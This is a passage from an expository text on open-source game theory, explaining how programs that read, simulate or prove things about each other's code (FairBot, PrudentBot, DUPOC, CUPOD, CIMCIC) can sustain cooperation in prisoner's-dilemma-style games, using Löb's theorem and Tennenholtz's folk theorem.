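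To sustain a chosen outcome, both players submit the same text, which states each player's part in it. Each program plays its part if the two texts match. If they differ, the program with the agreed text plays a strategy that holds the other player to its minimax payoff, so the other player can't gain by changing its program. An outcome that gave a player less than its minimax payoff could not be sustained, because in a two-player game each player can guarantee itself that payoff by submitting a program that ignores the other's text. In the prisoner's dilemma, that program always defects. Tennenholtz's theorem also covers games with more players, where the text specifies how the others punish a player who deviates.

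The players don't have to cooperate equally often. In an example from the interview with Filan, one player cooperates 60% of the time and the other always cooperates. With the standard payoffs, the first gets 3.4 on average and the second 1.8. The second player would like a better deal, but submitting any other program text would get it at most 1.

The theorem also applies to the uneven game, in which the staple maximiser gets 5 instead of 4 for defecting alone and 2 instead of 1 for mutual defection. Its minimax payoff is 2, while the paperclip maximiser's is still 1. Here are some agreements they might write into a shared text:

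| Agreement | Paperclip maximiser gets | Staple maximiser gets | Can a program equilibrium sustain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always cooperate | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| Staple maximiser defects half the time | 1.5 | 4 | Yes |
| Staple maximiser defects three-quarters of the time | 0.75 | 4.5 | No, because the paperclip maximiser gets less than 1 |
| Paperclip maximiser defects a quarter of the time | 3.25 | 2.25 | Yes |
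| Paperclip maximiser defects half the time | 3.5 | 1.5 | No, because the staple maximiser gets less than 2 |

If the paperclip maximiser always cooperates, the staple maximiser can defect up to two-thirds of the time. With the roles reversed, the paperclip maximiser can defect only up to a third of the time. This requires no relabelling symmetry, because the program text specifies what each player does. But the theorem doesn't determine which of the many possible agreements the players should choose, and this problem arises again after they have recognised one another.

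### Running the other program

A program could run the other program to find out what it does, regardless of how it is written. The obvious version runs the other program with this program's text as input and copies the resulting move. It cooperates with a program that always cooperates and defects against one that always defects. But if both players submit it, the first program runs the second, which runs the first again, and so on without end, so neither outputs a move.

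The obvious version does work if one player submits first and the other can see the submission before responding. The second player's best response is then a program that cooperates. For simultaneous submissions, Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a small change that makes the recursion stop. Later work calls the result the *epsilon-grounded FairBot*. Here epsilon, written ε, is a small probability:

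1. With probability ε, output C without running the other program.
2. Otherwise, run the other program with this program's text as its input, and output the same move.

When two of these programs meet, the first usually runs the second, which usually runs the first again. At each level there is a probability ε that the program stops and cooperates. Every program above it then copies that move, so both players' programs cooperate. The probability that a run involves exactly k nested simulations is (1 − ε)^k × ε, and the average number is

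(1 − ε)/ε.

If ε is 0.1, a run involves 9 nested simulations on average. The recursion can occasionally go much deeper, but it stops with probability 1.

Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Each player here makes only one real move, but cooperating outright in step 1 corresponds to the first round, and each simulation corresponds to looking back one round.

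To see whether an opponent gains by defecting, suppose it submits a program that defects with probability d against the epsilon-grounded FairBot. The FairBot defects only if it runs a simulation and the simulated opponent defects, so it cooperates with probability 1 − (1 − ε)d. With the standard payoffs, the opponent gains 1 when it defects and 3 when the FairBot cooperates. Its expected payoff is therefore

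d + 3[1 − (1 − ε)d] = 3 − (2 − 3ε)d.

When ε is below two-thirds, this payoff falls as d rises, so the opponent does best by always cooperating. Two epsilon-grounded FairBots then form a program equilibrium. When ε is above two-thirds, the FairBot cooperates without simulating its opponent so often that the opponent does better by always defecting.

The table shows how much computation each value of ε requires, and the payoff each maximiser would get by always defecting against the FairBot. Either maximiser would get 3 by cooperating.

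| ε | Average number of nested simulations between two FairBots | Payoff from defecting, standard game | Payoff from defecting, staple maximiser in the uneven game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | 1.03 | 2.03 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

The staple maximiser has more to gain by defecting in the uneven game, so it cooperates only if ε is below one-third. The limits on ε follow from the correlation thresholds in the last section. The FairBot cooperates for certain if the opponent cooperates and with probability ε if it defects. The difference between these probabilities, 1 − ε, has to exceed one-third for a player with the standard payoffs and two-thirds for the staple maximiser. The FairBot creates this difference by running the opponent's program, so players no longer have to estimate it from indirect evidence, and a causal decision theorist can count it as an effect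 of the program it submits.

Extra spaces, different variable names and lines that state a goal don't affect the FairBot's behaviour unless they change what the other program does. The FairBot also responds gradually to small departures from full cooperation. If the opponent cooperates 95% of the time and ε is 0.1, the FairBot cooperates 95.5% of the time, whereas CliqueBot would always defect. It is less clear whether a gradual response is the right one. Oesterheld told Filan that researchers have an intuitive idea of robustness but haven't made it part of the formal definition of an equilibrium. They don't agree on how severely a program should punish someone who defects 5% more often.

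Filan thought it wasteful for two programs to go back and forth many times before reaching an obvious result. Oesterheld replied that software could analyse the programs first and recognise common cases. For two epsilon-grounded FairBots, it could detect that every simulation leads back to cooperation, then output C at once.

### More players and longer memories

Copying the other player's move makes sense in the prisoner's dilemma, but other games may require a different response. Oesterheld therefore generalised the program so that it makes a chosen opening move with probability ε, and otherwise simulates the other player and applies a rule to the result. In the doctors' case, player 1's rule would be to order bird-flu medicine if the simulated player 2 orders malaria medicine. He proved that such a program shares properties with the corresponding strategy for the repeated game, such as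 how far an opponent can exploit it.

The rule can use only the opponent's last simulated move. It therefore can't express a strategy that defects forever after a single defection, or one that also depends on the player's own previous move. A program that ran several simulations to get this information might never finish. Suppose each program in a three-player game simulates both others with probability 1 − ε. If ε is 0.1, each program starts 1.8 new simulations on average, so the number of simulations tends to grow, and the probability that the process ever finishes is only 1 in 9.

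Simulating one opponent is sometimes enough to sustain cooperation among three players. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, describe a three-player dilemma in which each cooperator gives every player 1, while each defector keeps 2 for itself. Each program can simulate one randomly chosen opponent and copy its move. This works if ε, the probability that a program cooperates without simulating, is at most one-third. Defecting hurts every other player, so a program can punish a defection without knowing who defected first.

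In another of their games, the punisher does need to know why a player defected. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives all three players 3, or defect, which gives the defector 8. Player 1 can take 3 from either of them and give it to the other. A defector gains 5, so losing 3 because the other player defects in return does not deter it. If player 1 also takes 3 from the defector, the defector loses 6 in total, which is more than it gained. But if player 1 runs one simulation and sees player 2 defect, player 2 may only have been punishing player 3.

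Cooper and colleagues solve this by controlling the random numbers that the simulated programs receive. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a shared random sequence begins 0.7, 0.4, 0.9, 0.1. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below 0.2. Here there are three, so the program acts as if there were three earlier rounds. It simulates all the programs for each of those rounds, using the same sequence with one, two or three numbers removed from the front. With one number removed, a simulated program counts two earlier rounds, and with three removed it counts none and makes its opening move. All the simulations for a given round stop at the same point, so the process finishes however many players there are.

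Each program now has a complete history of simulated moves and can determine who defected first. Many of the simulations are duplicates, and running them all would take infinitely long on average for small ε. If a program stores each result and reuses it, the average running time is finite, and it grows as a polynomial in 1/ε, provided the rule for choosing a move is quick to compute.

Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for these programs when the programs share a random sequence. With any number of players, the programs can sustain any feasible payoffs that give every player strictly more than its minimax payoff. Some of these payoffs require the players to coordinate their random choices, for example by letting a shared coin toss decide who gets the larger share.

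The new method requires the players to agree on more than the simpler FairBot does. Filan objected that the world has many public sources of random numbers, and that players have no guidance on which one to use or how. Oesterheld accepted that this was a drawback. If the players choose slightly different values of ε, their programs still finish, but the simulations no longer correspond exactly to a repeated game.

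### Without shared random numbers

Without a shared random sequence, each program must use its own private random numbers in its simulations. One program may then simulate a history in which a player defects, while another simulates a history in which everyone cooperates, so the programs can't be sure of punishing the defector at the same time.

Cooper and colleagues illustrate the consequences with three pirates dividing 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects alone gets 14 and the others get nothing. Each pirate can also hire a lawyer, and if two do, every pirate gets 9 whatever the third does. Two pirates can therefore hold the third to 9, which is less than the 10 each gets from full cooperation, so by Tennenholtz's theorem a program equilibrium can sustain full cooperation.

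The simulation-based programs can't sustain cooperation with private random numbers. Suppose the first pirate's program defects with probability three-quarters, and within any one program's simulations it defects either in every round or in none. Each of the other two programs then detects the defection with probability at most three-quarters, independently of the other. Both hire lawyers only nine times in sixteen, and the first pirate gets 10.75 on average. If the other programs punish by defecting instead of hiring lawyers, the first pirate gets about 10.66. Both payoffs are higher than the 10 it would get by cooperating.

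More elaborate simulations don't solve the problem. Cooper and colleagues call a program *simulationist* if it uses the other players' programs only by running them, and only on inputs that are the players' programs or simulationist programs. They also require that no program can punish others by running forever. Under these conditions, simulationist programs can't sustain full cooperation among the pirates without shared random numbers, so simulation can't reproduce all of Tennenholtz's theorem.

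The limitation doesn't affect the two maximisers. Cooper and colleagues prove that private random numbers are enough when each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from the players' moves. Both games have this form. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if the other cooperates and also gets 1 if it defects. The uneven game differs in that the staple maximiser gets 2 rather than 1 for defecting. The programs can therefore sustain every agreement in the earlier table that a program equilibrium allows. The same result covers the game in which player 1 has to identify the first defector, where cooperation is stable if ε is below one-sixth.

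Players in unequal positions may also do better with different programs. In one of the paper's trust games, player 1 can keep $3 or send it to player 2, which doubles it to $6. Player 2 can then keep all $6 or return $4. The private-sequence programs described above can't make sending and returning an equilibrium. But it is an equilibrium if player 2 submits a program that always returns the $4, and player 1 submits one that simulates player 2 twice, with independent random numbers, and sends the $3 only if both simulations return the $4.

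The second simulation removes player 2's incentive to be greedy. If player 2's program were greedy with probability q and player 1 simulated it only once, player 2 would expect (1 − q)(2 + 4q) dollars. This is $2 when q is zero but $2.25 when q is one-quarter, so player 2 would gain from occasional greed. With two simulations, the expected amount is (1 − q)²(2 + 4q) dollars, which is highest when q is zero. Player 1 can run both simulations safely because player 2's program doesn't run any of its own.

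### Running a program without understanding it

A simulation-based program must be able to run the other program, but it doesn't have to understand how it works. This is an advantage over the proof-based FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that the other program will. Cooper and colleagues note that proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible, whereas a program can simulate the network by running it.

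The FairBot's simulation shows what the other program does, but not whether it would have acted differently against a defector. The FairBot therefore cooperates with a program that always cooperates, and its owner gets 3 instead of the 4 that defecting would have earned. Oesterheld wasn't sure how serious a fault this is. A skilled opponent might choose at random from a list of programs, where the first always cooperates, the second cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the first, and so on. A program that meets the first one might be inside a simulation run by the second, so defecting could lead the second to defect in return. But in a tournament with many careless entrants, Oesterheld would expect a program that always cooperates to be a mistake and would try to exploit it.

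One way to test for such a program is to let players run each other's programs without reading them. As Oesterheld described the idea to Filan, a player could simulate the other program and supply a fixed answer whenever it requests the move of the player's own program. If the answer is "defect" and the other program still cooperates, its cooperation doesn't depend on that move. The test requires control over everything the other program receives, because a program that could distinguish a simulation from the real game could cooperate in one and defect in the other.

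## Proving that the other program will cooperate

The simulation-based FairBot runs the other program, but it sometimes has to cooperate without running the other program so that the chain of simulations stops. A program can instead read the other's code and look for a proof that the other will cooperate. If the other program's whole text is "output C", the proof is short. If both programs are looking for such a proof, a theorem of mathematical logic shows that both succeed, even though each search seems to depend on the result of the other.

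### FairBot with proofs

A formal proof system consists of axioms and rules of inference precise enough for a machine to check every step of a proof. The usual choice here is Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. It can also express statements about programs and proofs, because one can encode any text as a number. "Program X outputs C when it reads program Y" then becomes a statement about numbers, and so does "this statement has a proof".

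Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, define a proof-based FairBot:

1. Search for a proof in Peano Arithmetic that the other program outputs C when it reads this program's text.
2. If there is such a proof, output C. Otherwise output D.

FairBot refers to its own text by quining, as CliqueBot does. For now, we assume that FairBot can search every proof, however long. No computer could finish such a search, so Barasz and colleagues treat this FairBot as a logical formula rather than a runnable program.

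FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates. It defects against one that always defects, provided that the proof system is *sound*, meaning that everything it proves is true. Soundness also protects FairBot against every other opponent:

1. Suppose FairBot outputs C.
2. Then there is a proof that the other program outputs C.
3. The proof system is sound, so the other program does output C.

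FairBot therefore never cooperates alone and never gets 0. Barasz and colleagues call a program with this property *unexploitable*.

The outcome is harder to see when FairBot meets FairBot. Each cooperates if there is a proof that the other does, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. Each program seems to need the other to cooperate first, which suggests that both will defect. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) report in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* that they asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty a version of this question, and about 95% expected the programs to defect.

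### Löb's theorem

Write □P for "P has a proof" and → for "implies". In 1955 Martin Löb proved the following about Peano Arithmetic and its extensions:

If the system can prove □P → P, then it can prove P.

This assumption is a strong one, because Löb's theorem implies that a sound system can prove "if P has a proof, then P" only for statements P that it can already prove. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) illustrates this with the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture about prime numbers. If Peano Arithmetic could prove "if the Riemann hypothesis has a proof, then it is true", it could also prove the hypothesis itself, whether or not the hypothesis is true.

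The theorem has a more welcome consequence when believing something makes it true. Critch and colleagues recall a story by the logician Raymond Smullyan about a cure that works if and only if the patient believes in it. A patient who knows this and reasons as the proof system does will come to believe in the cure, so it will work.

Löb's proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let Ψ be the sentence "if this sentence has a proof, then P", or □Ψ → P. The system can then reason as follows:

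1. Suppose Ψ has a proof. Checking that proof gives a proof of □Ψ. Ψ and □Ψ together give P, so P has a proof too. This establishes □Ψ → □P.
2. By assumption, □P → P. Combining this with step 1 gives □Ψ → P.
3. But □Ψ → P is Ψ itself, so the system has now proved Ψ.
4. Checking that proof gives □Ψ, and step 2 then gives P.

### Why two FairBots cooperate

Vladimir Slepnev was the first to prove that two FairBots cooperate, and Barasz and colleagues give a version of the proof that treats the two programs as distinct. Suppose the paperclip and staple maximisers each submit a FairBot. Let A be the statement that the paperclip maximiser's FairBot outputs C, and B the statement that the staple maximiser's FairBot outputs C. Peano Arithmetic can prove each of these lines:

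1. □B → A, and □A → B. (This is how the two programs work.)
2. (□A and □B) → (A and B). (This follows from line 1.)
3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B). (A proof of both statements yields a proof of each.)
4. □(A and B) → (A and B). (This combines lines 2 and 3.)
5. A and B. (This applies Löb's theorem to line 4.)

Since there is a proof that both programs cooperate, each one's search succeeds, and both output C.

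The same argument doesn't work for defection. It would need the line "if there is a proof that both defect, then both defect", but FairBot looks only for proofs of cooperation and defects when there is none. A proof of defection rules out a proof of cooperation only if the system is *consistent*, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its opposite. If Peano Arithmetic is consistent, it can't prove that it is. This is one of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, and it also follows from Löb's theorem when P is a contradiction.

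The five-line proof doesn't require the programs to have the same text or their owners to want the same thing. The two doctors who disagree about an epidemic could also use it. Player 1's program orders bird-flu medicine if it finds a proof that player 2's program orders malaria medicine, and player 2's program orders malaria medicine if it finds a proof that player 1's orders bird-flu medicine. Every line still holds when A and B are redefined as those two orders.

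Two FairBots also form a program equilibrium. A player facing a FairBot can get 3, 1 or 0, but cannot get the 4 for defecting alone, so no other program does better than the 3 from mutual cooperation. In the uneven game, the staple maximiser likewise cannot get the 5 for defecting alone. The simulation-based FairBot deterred the staple maximiser in that game only if it cooperated blindly less than a third of the time. The proof-based FairBot never cooperates blindly, so it needs no such limit.

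Critch thinks this result challenges causal decision theory. If two FairBots on separate computers print their moves at the same moment, neither printout affects the other, so a causal argument seems to favour printing D. But no program can print D while a FairBot facing it prints C. If the programs count as the agents, this is Lewis's dispute about copies again. The dispute doesn't arise for the owners, who only choose which program to submit.

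### PrudentBot

Like the simulation-based FairBot, the proof-based version cooperates with a program that always cooperates, so it gets 3 when it could have got 4 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a real fault. They give the example of a person with a cold who is deciding whether to go out and risk infecting friends. The virus could mutate and put the person in hospital, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, the person and the virus are in a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus always cooperates, yet people don't feel obliged to cooperate in return by spreading it.

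Their remedy, PrudentBot, outputs C only if it finds both of these proofs:

1. A proof in Peano Arithmetic that the other program outputs C against PrudentBot.
2. A proof that the other program outputs D against a program that always defects. For this search, PrudentBot may also use the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent.

The extra axiom is necessary because FairBot defects against a constant defector only when there is no proof that the defector will cooperate. An inconsistent system would prove everything, including that the defector will cooperate, so showing that no such proof exists requires assuming consistency. With the axiom, PrudentBot can prove that FairBot would defect, so FairBot passes the second test. The remaining test is circular in the same way as between two FairBots, and Löb's theorem resolves it in favour of cooperation. PrudentBot cooperates with itself for the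 same reason.

PrudentBot is also unexploitable, because it never cooperates without a proof that the other program will. A program that always cooperates fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects and gets 4.

PrudentBot needs to check how the other program acts toward a third program in order to distinguish FairBot from a program that always cooperates. Suppose a program decides only by what it can prove about the other program's move against itself. If Peano Arithmetic proves that this program cooperates with FairBot, then it also cooperates with every program that always cooperates, because FairBot provably cooperates in return and the program's checks therefore give the same results for both.

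No program does best against every opponent, because for any program X, someone can write an opponent that cooperates with every program except X. Barasz and colleagues' TrollBot, for example, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with a program that always defects, so it defects against PrudentBot. They thought programs like TrollBot were unlikely to arise naturally and that PrudentBot might be good enough against the rest, but they found no precise sense in which PrudentBot is the best choice.

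### Searching with a limit

A runnable program has to stop searching at some point, so Critch studies a FairBot that considers only proofs of at most k characters. There are finitely many texts of that length, so the search always ends. Critch and colleagues call this program DUPOC(k), for "defect unless proof of cooperation".

The limit on proof length, k, can change the result even against simple opponents. If k is 10 characters, DUPOC defects against a program that always cooperates, because the proof that the program will cooperate takes more than 10 characters. If k is a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, Critch and colleagues expect proofs about such simple programs to fit easily.

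To find out what two DUPOCs do, Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for limited proofs. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k. In the form needed here, the theorem is:

If the system can prove that, for every k, p(k) is true whenever it has a proof of at most k characters, then the system can prove p(k) for every k above some threshold.

This holds even though each step in Löb's argument makes the proof longer, because one can write the argument once, in a fixed number of characters, for all values of k. Adapting it to a particular k mainly requires writing that number down. A billion has only ten digits, so the proof grows far more slowly than the limit.

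Let p(k) be the statement "DUPOC(k) cooperates with DUPOC(k)". If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, DUPOC(k) finds it and cooperates, which makes p(k) true. The theorem then implies that two copies of DUPOC(k) cooperate whenever k is large enough.

The result also holds when the programs act with some randomness. Critch and colleagues describe a version of DUPOC that looks for a proof that the other program cooperates with probability at least q, and cooperates with probability q if it finds one. If q is at least one-half and k is large, two such programs both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, or q² if their random choices are independent. With q at 0.95, they both cooperate about nine times in ten. The ordinary DUPOC would defect against a program that cooperated only 95% of the time, because it would find no proof that the program cooperates.

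Running time is a more serious obstacle. A search that tries texts in alphabetical order takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem holds for any search order. If both programs try the known proof of their mutual cooperation first, they finish almost at once, but this requires their designers to have anticipated the match. In 2022, Critch and colleagues still listed building DUPOCs with a more general search that would finish on an ordinary computer as an open problem, though they expected this to be possible.

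### The mirror image

CUPOD(k), for "cooperate unless proof of defection", reverses DUPOC's default. It outputs D if it finds a proof of at most k characters that the other program will defect, and otherwise outputs C. It looks more generous than DUPOC because, with a sound proof system, it never defects against a program that cooperates.

When two CUPODs meet, however, they both defect if k is large. The argument is the same as for DUPOC, with cooperation and defection swapped. If "CUPOD(k) defects against CUPOD(k)" has a proof of at most k characters, CUPOD(k) finds the proof and defects, which makes the statement true. Critch's theorem then implies that such a proof exists when k is large. This circular argument proves whichever statement the programs search for, which is that the other program cooperates for DUPOCs and that it defects for CUPODs.

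The table shows the results for large k, with the move of the program on the left first.

| | Always cooperates | Always defects | DUPOC | CUPOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DUPOC** | C, C | D, D | C, C | D, C |
| **CUPOD** | C, C | D, D | C, D | D, D |

CUPOD gets 0 against DUPOC and 1 against itself. DUPOC gets 3 against itself and 4 against CUPOD.

Critch and colleagues conjectured that DUPOC would defect while CUPOD cooperated, but they couldn't prove it. An argument from symmetry looked promising, but swapping C and D in the two programs doesn't swap the letters inside the proof checker that both of them use. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, which also considers programs with partial information about each other, solve this by constructing a proof system that treats the two letters alike. It adds to Peano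 Arithmetic one symbol for C and one for D, and an axiom that one of them stands for 0 and the other for 1, without settling which. Their argument then runs as follows:

1. Exchanging C and D throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length.
2. Exchanging C and D throughout the text of DUPOC(k) gives CUPOD(k).
3. So when DUPOC(k) meets CUPOD(k), one search succeeds exactly when the other does, and the two programs make opposite moves.
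4. DUPOC never cooperates with a program that defects. DUPOC therefore defects, and CUPOD cooperates.

This holds for every k because the argument doesn't require estimating the length of a proof. The exchange works because neither program mentions the payoffs. The prisoner's dilemma itself has no symmetry that pairs one player's cooperation with the other's defection. The theorem covers the proof system that Duclaux and colleagues built. In a system that fixed C as 0 and D as 1, a proof's mirror image might have a different length or not exist, so the argument would need changes.

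Duclaux and colleagues checked their results with Lean, a language for writing mathematics in which a small core program verifies every step. Language models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines, but this doesn't make the proofs less reliable, since the core program checks them whoever wrote them. Human readers still have to judge whether ten basic definitions, and the existing library of logic they build on, describe the intended programs and proof system, because no machine can check this. In the earlier theory, Critch and colleagues had assumed that the effort of verifying a proof inside the system grows in proportion to the proof's length. Duclaux and colleagues instead proved a much weaker bound for their own system and showed that it is enough for the limited version of Löb's theorem.

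PrudentBot is harder to adapt to a limit on proof length. Duclaux and colleagues define a version that looks for both of its proofs within k symbols. To cooperate with its own copy, it has to prove that the copy would defect against a program that always defects, which means proving that the copy's search would fail. A proof that a search fails can be longer than the search allows. They show this with a program that looks for a proof that it will defect, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. If it found a proof, it would cooperate and the proof would be wrong. In a sound system it therefore finds none and defects, but no proof that it defects fits within its own limit. Whether the limited PrudentBot cooperates with itself depends on an unsolved problem about how long such proofs have to be.

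### Maximising utility by proof search

FairBot, PrudentBot and DUPOC are written to aim for cooperation, and they would play the same way if the payoffs changed. An agent could instead use proofs to work out what each move leads to and choose the best one. Suppose the agent knows the complete code of the game, including its own code and the other agent's. It searches all proofs up to some length for statements of the form "if this agent outputs move a, its payoff is u", then outputs the move with the highest payoff it found. The agent never runs its own code, so the search always ends.

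Let agent 1 be a paperclip maximiser of this kind, with moves called C and D. Let agent 2 be a staple maximiser of the same kind, with moves called "cooperate" and "defect". Suppose there is a short proof that agent 1 plays C if and only if agent 2 plays "cooperate". The rest follows quickly:

1. If agent 1 plays C, agent 2 plays "cooperate", and agent 1 gets 3 paperclips.
2. If agent 1 plays D, agent 2 plays "defect", and agent 1 gets 1 paperclip.
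3. The proofs of these two statements are only slightly longer than the proof they start from, so agent 1 finds them and plays C.
4. Agent 2 finds the corresponding statements about staples and plays "cooperate".

The starting proof connects the agents' acts, and each agent applies its own utility function to the results, so they don't need a common goal or common names for their moves. Such a proof is available when one agent's code and payoffs are the same as the other's with the names changed, as in the earlier argument about twins in a red room and a blue room. The agents then carry out the relabelling argument themselves. They also reason as logical decision theories recommend, because each asks what would follow for both agents if its own code gave a particular output.

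The uneven game has no relabelling symmetry, so the starting proof has to come from somewhere else. Löb's theorem might supply it. If the connection between the two agents' moves were provable, the paperclip maximiser would find that cooperating yields 3 and defecting yields 1, while the staple maximiser would find that cooperating yields 3 and defecting yields 2. Both would cooperate, so the connection would hold.

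The argument fails at the words "both would cooperate". The agent compares every payoff it finds, so proving that it will play C requires proving that it won't also find a proof that defecting yields 42. An inconsistent system would contain such a proof, and the system can't prove its own consistency. FairBot avoids this difficulty because a single proof is enough to make it cooperate, whatever else it can prove.

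### Spurious proofs

These agents use the "if" of standard logic, in which "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. So if an agent in fact cooperates, the statement "if this agent defects, it gets 42" is true, and so is "if this agent defects, it gets 0". A *spurious proof* establishes a statement like this about an act the agent doesn't take, and the statement is true only because the agent doesn't take it. This is the problem of counterpossibles again, occurring in a working program.

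An agent won't be misled by exaggerated payoffs if it compares all the payoffs it can prove. If it found a proof that defecting yields 42, it would defect, and in a sound proof system it would then get 42. The game doesn't offer that payoff, so the proof can't exist. An outsider who trusts the proof system can reason this way, but the agent can't, because the argument relies on the soundness of the system the agent itself uses.

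One could make the agent easier to prove things about. Suppose it plays C whenever it finds proofs that cooperating pays X and defecting pays Y, with X greater than Y, and plays D if it finds no such pair. Löb's theorem now applies, and two of these agents cooperate even in the uneven game. But consider what the agent does when it meets Soares's rock with "cooperate" written on it:

1. Suppose there is a proof that the agent plays C.
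2. Then there is also a proof of "if the agent plays D, it gets 0", because the condition is provably false.
3. The rock cooperates, so there is a proof of "if the agent plays C, it gets 3".
4. The agent finds this pair of statements and plays C, because 3 is more than 0.
5. A proof that the agent plays C would therefore make it play C. By Löb's theorem, there is such a proof, and the agent plays C.

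The agent gets 3 when it could have had 4. It can also prove that defecting yields 4, but its rule makes it disregard that proof once it has found the other pair. The agent could instead act on whichever comparison it proves first, since a genuine proof will often be shorter than a spurious one. The other agent would then have to prove which proof the first agent finds first, not just that one exists, which makes it harder for the two agents to establish that they will cooperate.

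Spurious proofs have also misled researchers. Critch and colleagues describe a program called DIMCID(k), which defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other program defects". They stated that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, as its description suggests. Duclaux and colleagues prove that, for large enough k, it defects against every program. If there were a proof that DIMCID defects, then "DIMCID cooperates" would be provably false, which would make the conditional provable too. DIMCID would find that proof and defect. By Löb's theorem, it therefore does defect, whatever its opponent does.

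### Cooperating on a conditional

Critch and colleagues' CIMCIC(k) is a similar program without this fault. It cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other program cooperates", and otherwise defects. DUPOC has to prove that the other program cooperates without assuming "if I cooperate".

Critch and colleagues show that two CIMCICs cooperate for large k, even though each cooperates only if its cooperation brings about the other's. If there were a short proof that both cooperate, a slightly longer proof would establish the conditional that each program is looking for, and both would cooperate. The limited version of Löb's theorem therefore applies. By the same argument, CIMCIC and DUPOC cooperate with each other.

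Spurious proofs can't lead CIMCIC to cooperate while the other program defects. CIMCIC cooperates when it finds a proof of its conditional, which makes the condition "if I cooperate" true, so in a sound system the other program must cooperate too. DIMCID defects when it proves a conditional about cooperating, so that conditional can be true merely because DIMCID doesn't cooperate. A utility maximiser can face the same problem, because it needs a conditional for each possible move but makes only one. CIMCIC avoids the problem by not comparing moves, but as a result it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though defecting would give it more utility.

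### What the programs recognise in each other

These programs' choices don't depend on how similar they are to each other. Two CUPODs defect against each other even though their texts are identical. DUPOC is CUPOD with C and D exchanged, and when the two meet, DUPOC defects while CUPOD cooperates. DUPOC and CIMCIC cooperate with each other even though they search for proofs of different statements.

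Barasz and colleagues prove a general result about any program whose move depends only on what it can prove about how the other program acts, towards itself or towards simpler programs of the same type. Such a program treats two opponents alike if they provably behave alike against everyone, however different their code is. This class includes FairBot and PrudentBot but not CliqueBot, which compares source code.

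FairBot and DUPOC check whether the other program will cooperate with them. PrudentBot also checks that the other program would not cooperate with a constant defector. A program that passes both tests is disposed to cooperate conditionally, since it cooperates with PrudentBot but not with the defector. A program can have this disposition whatever its owner wants and whatever decision theory its owner accepts.

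A program that is disposed to cooperate also needs the other program to be able to prove this. If a cooperative program's code is too tangled to analyse within k characters, DUPOC defects against it. Critch and colleagues count this as an advantage, because it rewards programs that are easy to verify.

They suggest that organisations could use the same idea. Two institutions might each have a policy of cooperating once they know that the other will. They could inspect each other's rules and staff, then sign a statement, with no penalties attached, predicting that both will cooperate. Each institution would read the statement, conclude that the other will cooperate, and so cooperate too, making the prediction true. But if both institutions had policies like CUPOD's, which cooperate until they are sure that the other will defect, opening their records to each other might lead both to defect.

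The theorems apply to programs that search for formal proofs, and nobody has shown that an institution's policies and habits work in the same way. Barasz and colleagues didn't think their results would be straightforward to apply to governments or companies. They also pointed out that their set-up depends on a perfectly reliable exchange of source code.

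## Whether differently written cooperators recognise one another

Players who write their programs separately may choose different methods. The paperclip maximiser might submit a FairBot that simulates its opponent, while the staple maximiser submits one that searches for proofs. Each program cooperates with its own copy, but that doesn't guarantee that the two will cooperate with each other.

### A simulator meets a prover

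The simulating FairBot cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs the other program and copies its move. The proving FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program will. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, showed that these two programs cooperate with each other. In his argument, "cooperates" means "cooperates for certain", and the search for proofs has no length limit:

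1. If there is a proof that the simulating FairBot cooperates, the proving FairBot finds it and cooperates.
2. If the proving FairBot cooperates, so does the simulating FairBot, because it either cooperates outright or copies that move.
3. Both of these statements follow from the programs' code, so the proof system can establish them. It can therefore prove "if there is a proof that the simulating FairBot cooperates, then it cooperates".
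4. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove that the simulating FairBot cooperates.
5. The proving FairBot finds this proof and cooperates, and the simulating FairBot does the same.

Oesterheld's explanation of the result is that playing against the simulating FairBot is like playing against a copy. CIMCIC, which searches for a proof of "if I cooperate, the other program cooperates", has an even easier task, because that conditional follows directly from the simulating FairBot's code, without Löb's theorem.

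PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it and that the other program defects against a constant defector. The simulating FairBot fails the second condition because it cooperates with a constant defector with probability ε. Oesterheld's version of PrudentBot relaxes that condition to a proof that the other program defects against a constant defector with probability at least θ, and it cooperates with the simulating FairBot if θ is no more than 1 − ε.

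If ε is 0.1, a PrudentBot with θ at 0.9 cooperates, but one with θ at 0.95 defects. When it defects, PrudentBot gets 1.3 on average and the simulating FairBot gets 0.9, whereas mutual cooperation would have given each of them 3. Two owners who both want to cooperate could fail to do so because they chose ε and θ separately.

The table shows the left-hand program's move first. The simulating FairBot's D against CliqueBot means that it defects with probability 1 − ε.

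| | CliqueBot | Simulating FairBot | Proving FairBot | PrudentBot | Always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CliqueBot** | C, C | D, D | D, D | D, D | D, C |
| **Simulating FairBot** | D, D | C, C | C, C | C, C if θ ≤ 1 − ε | C, C |
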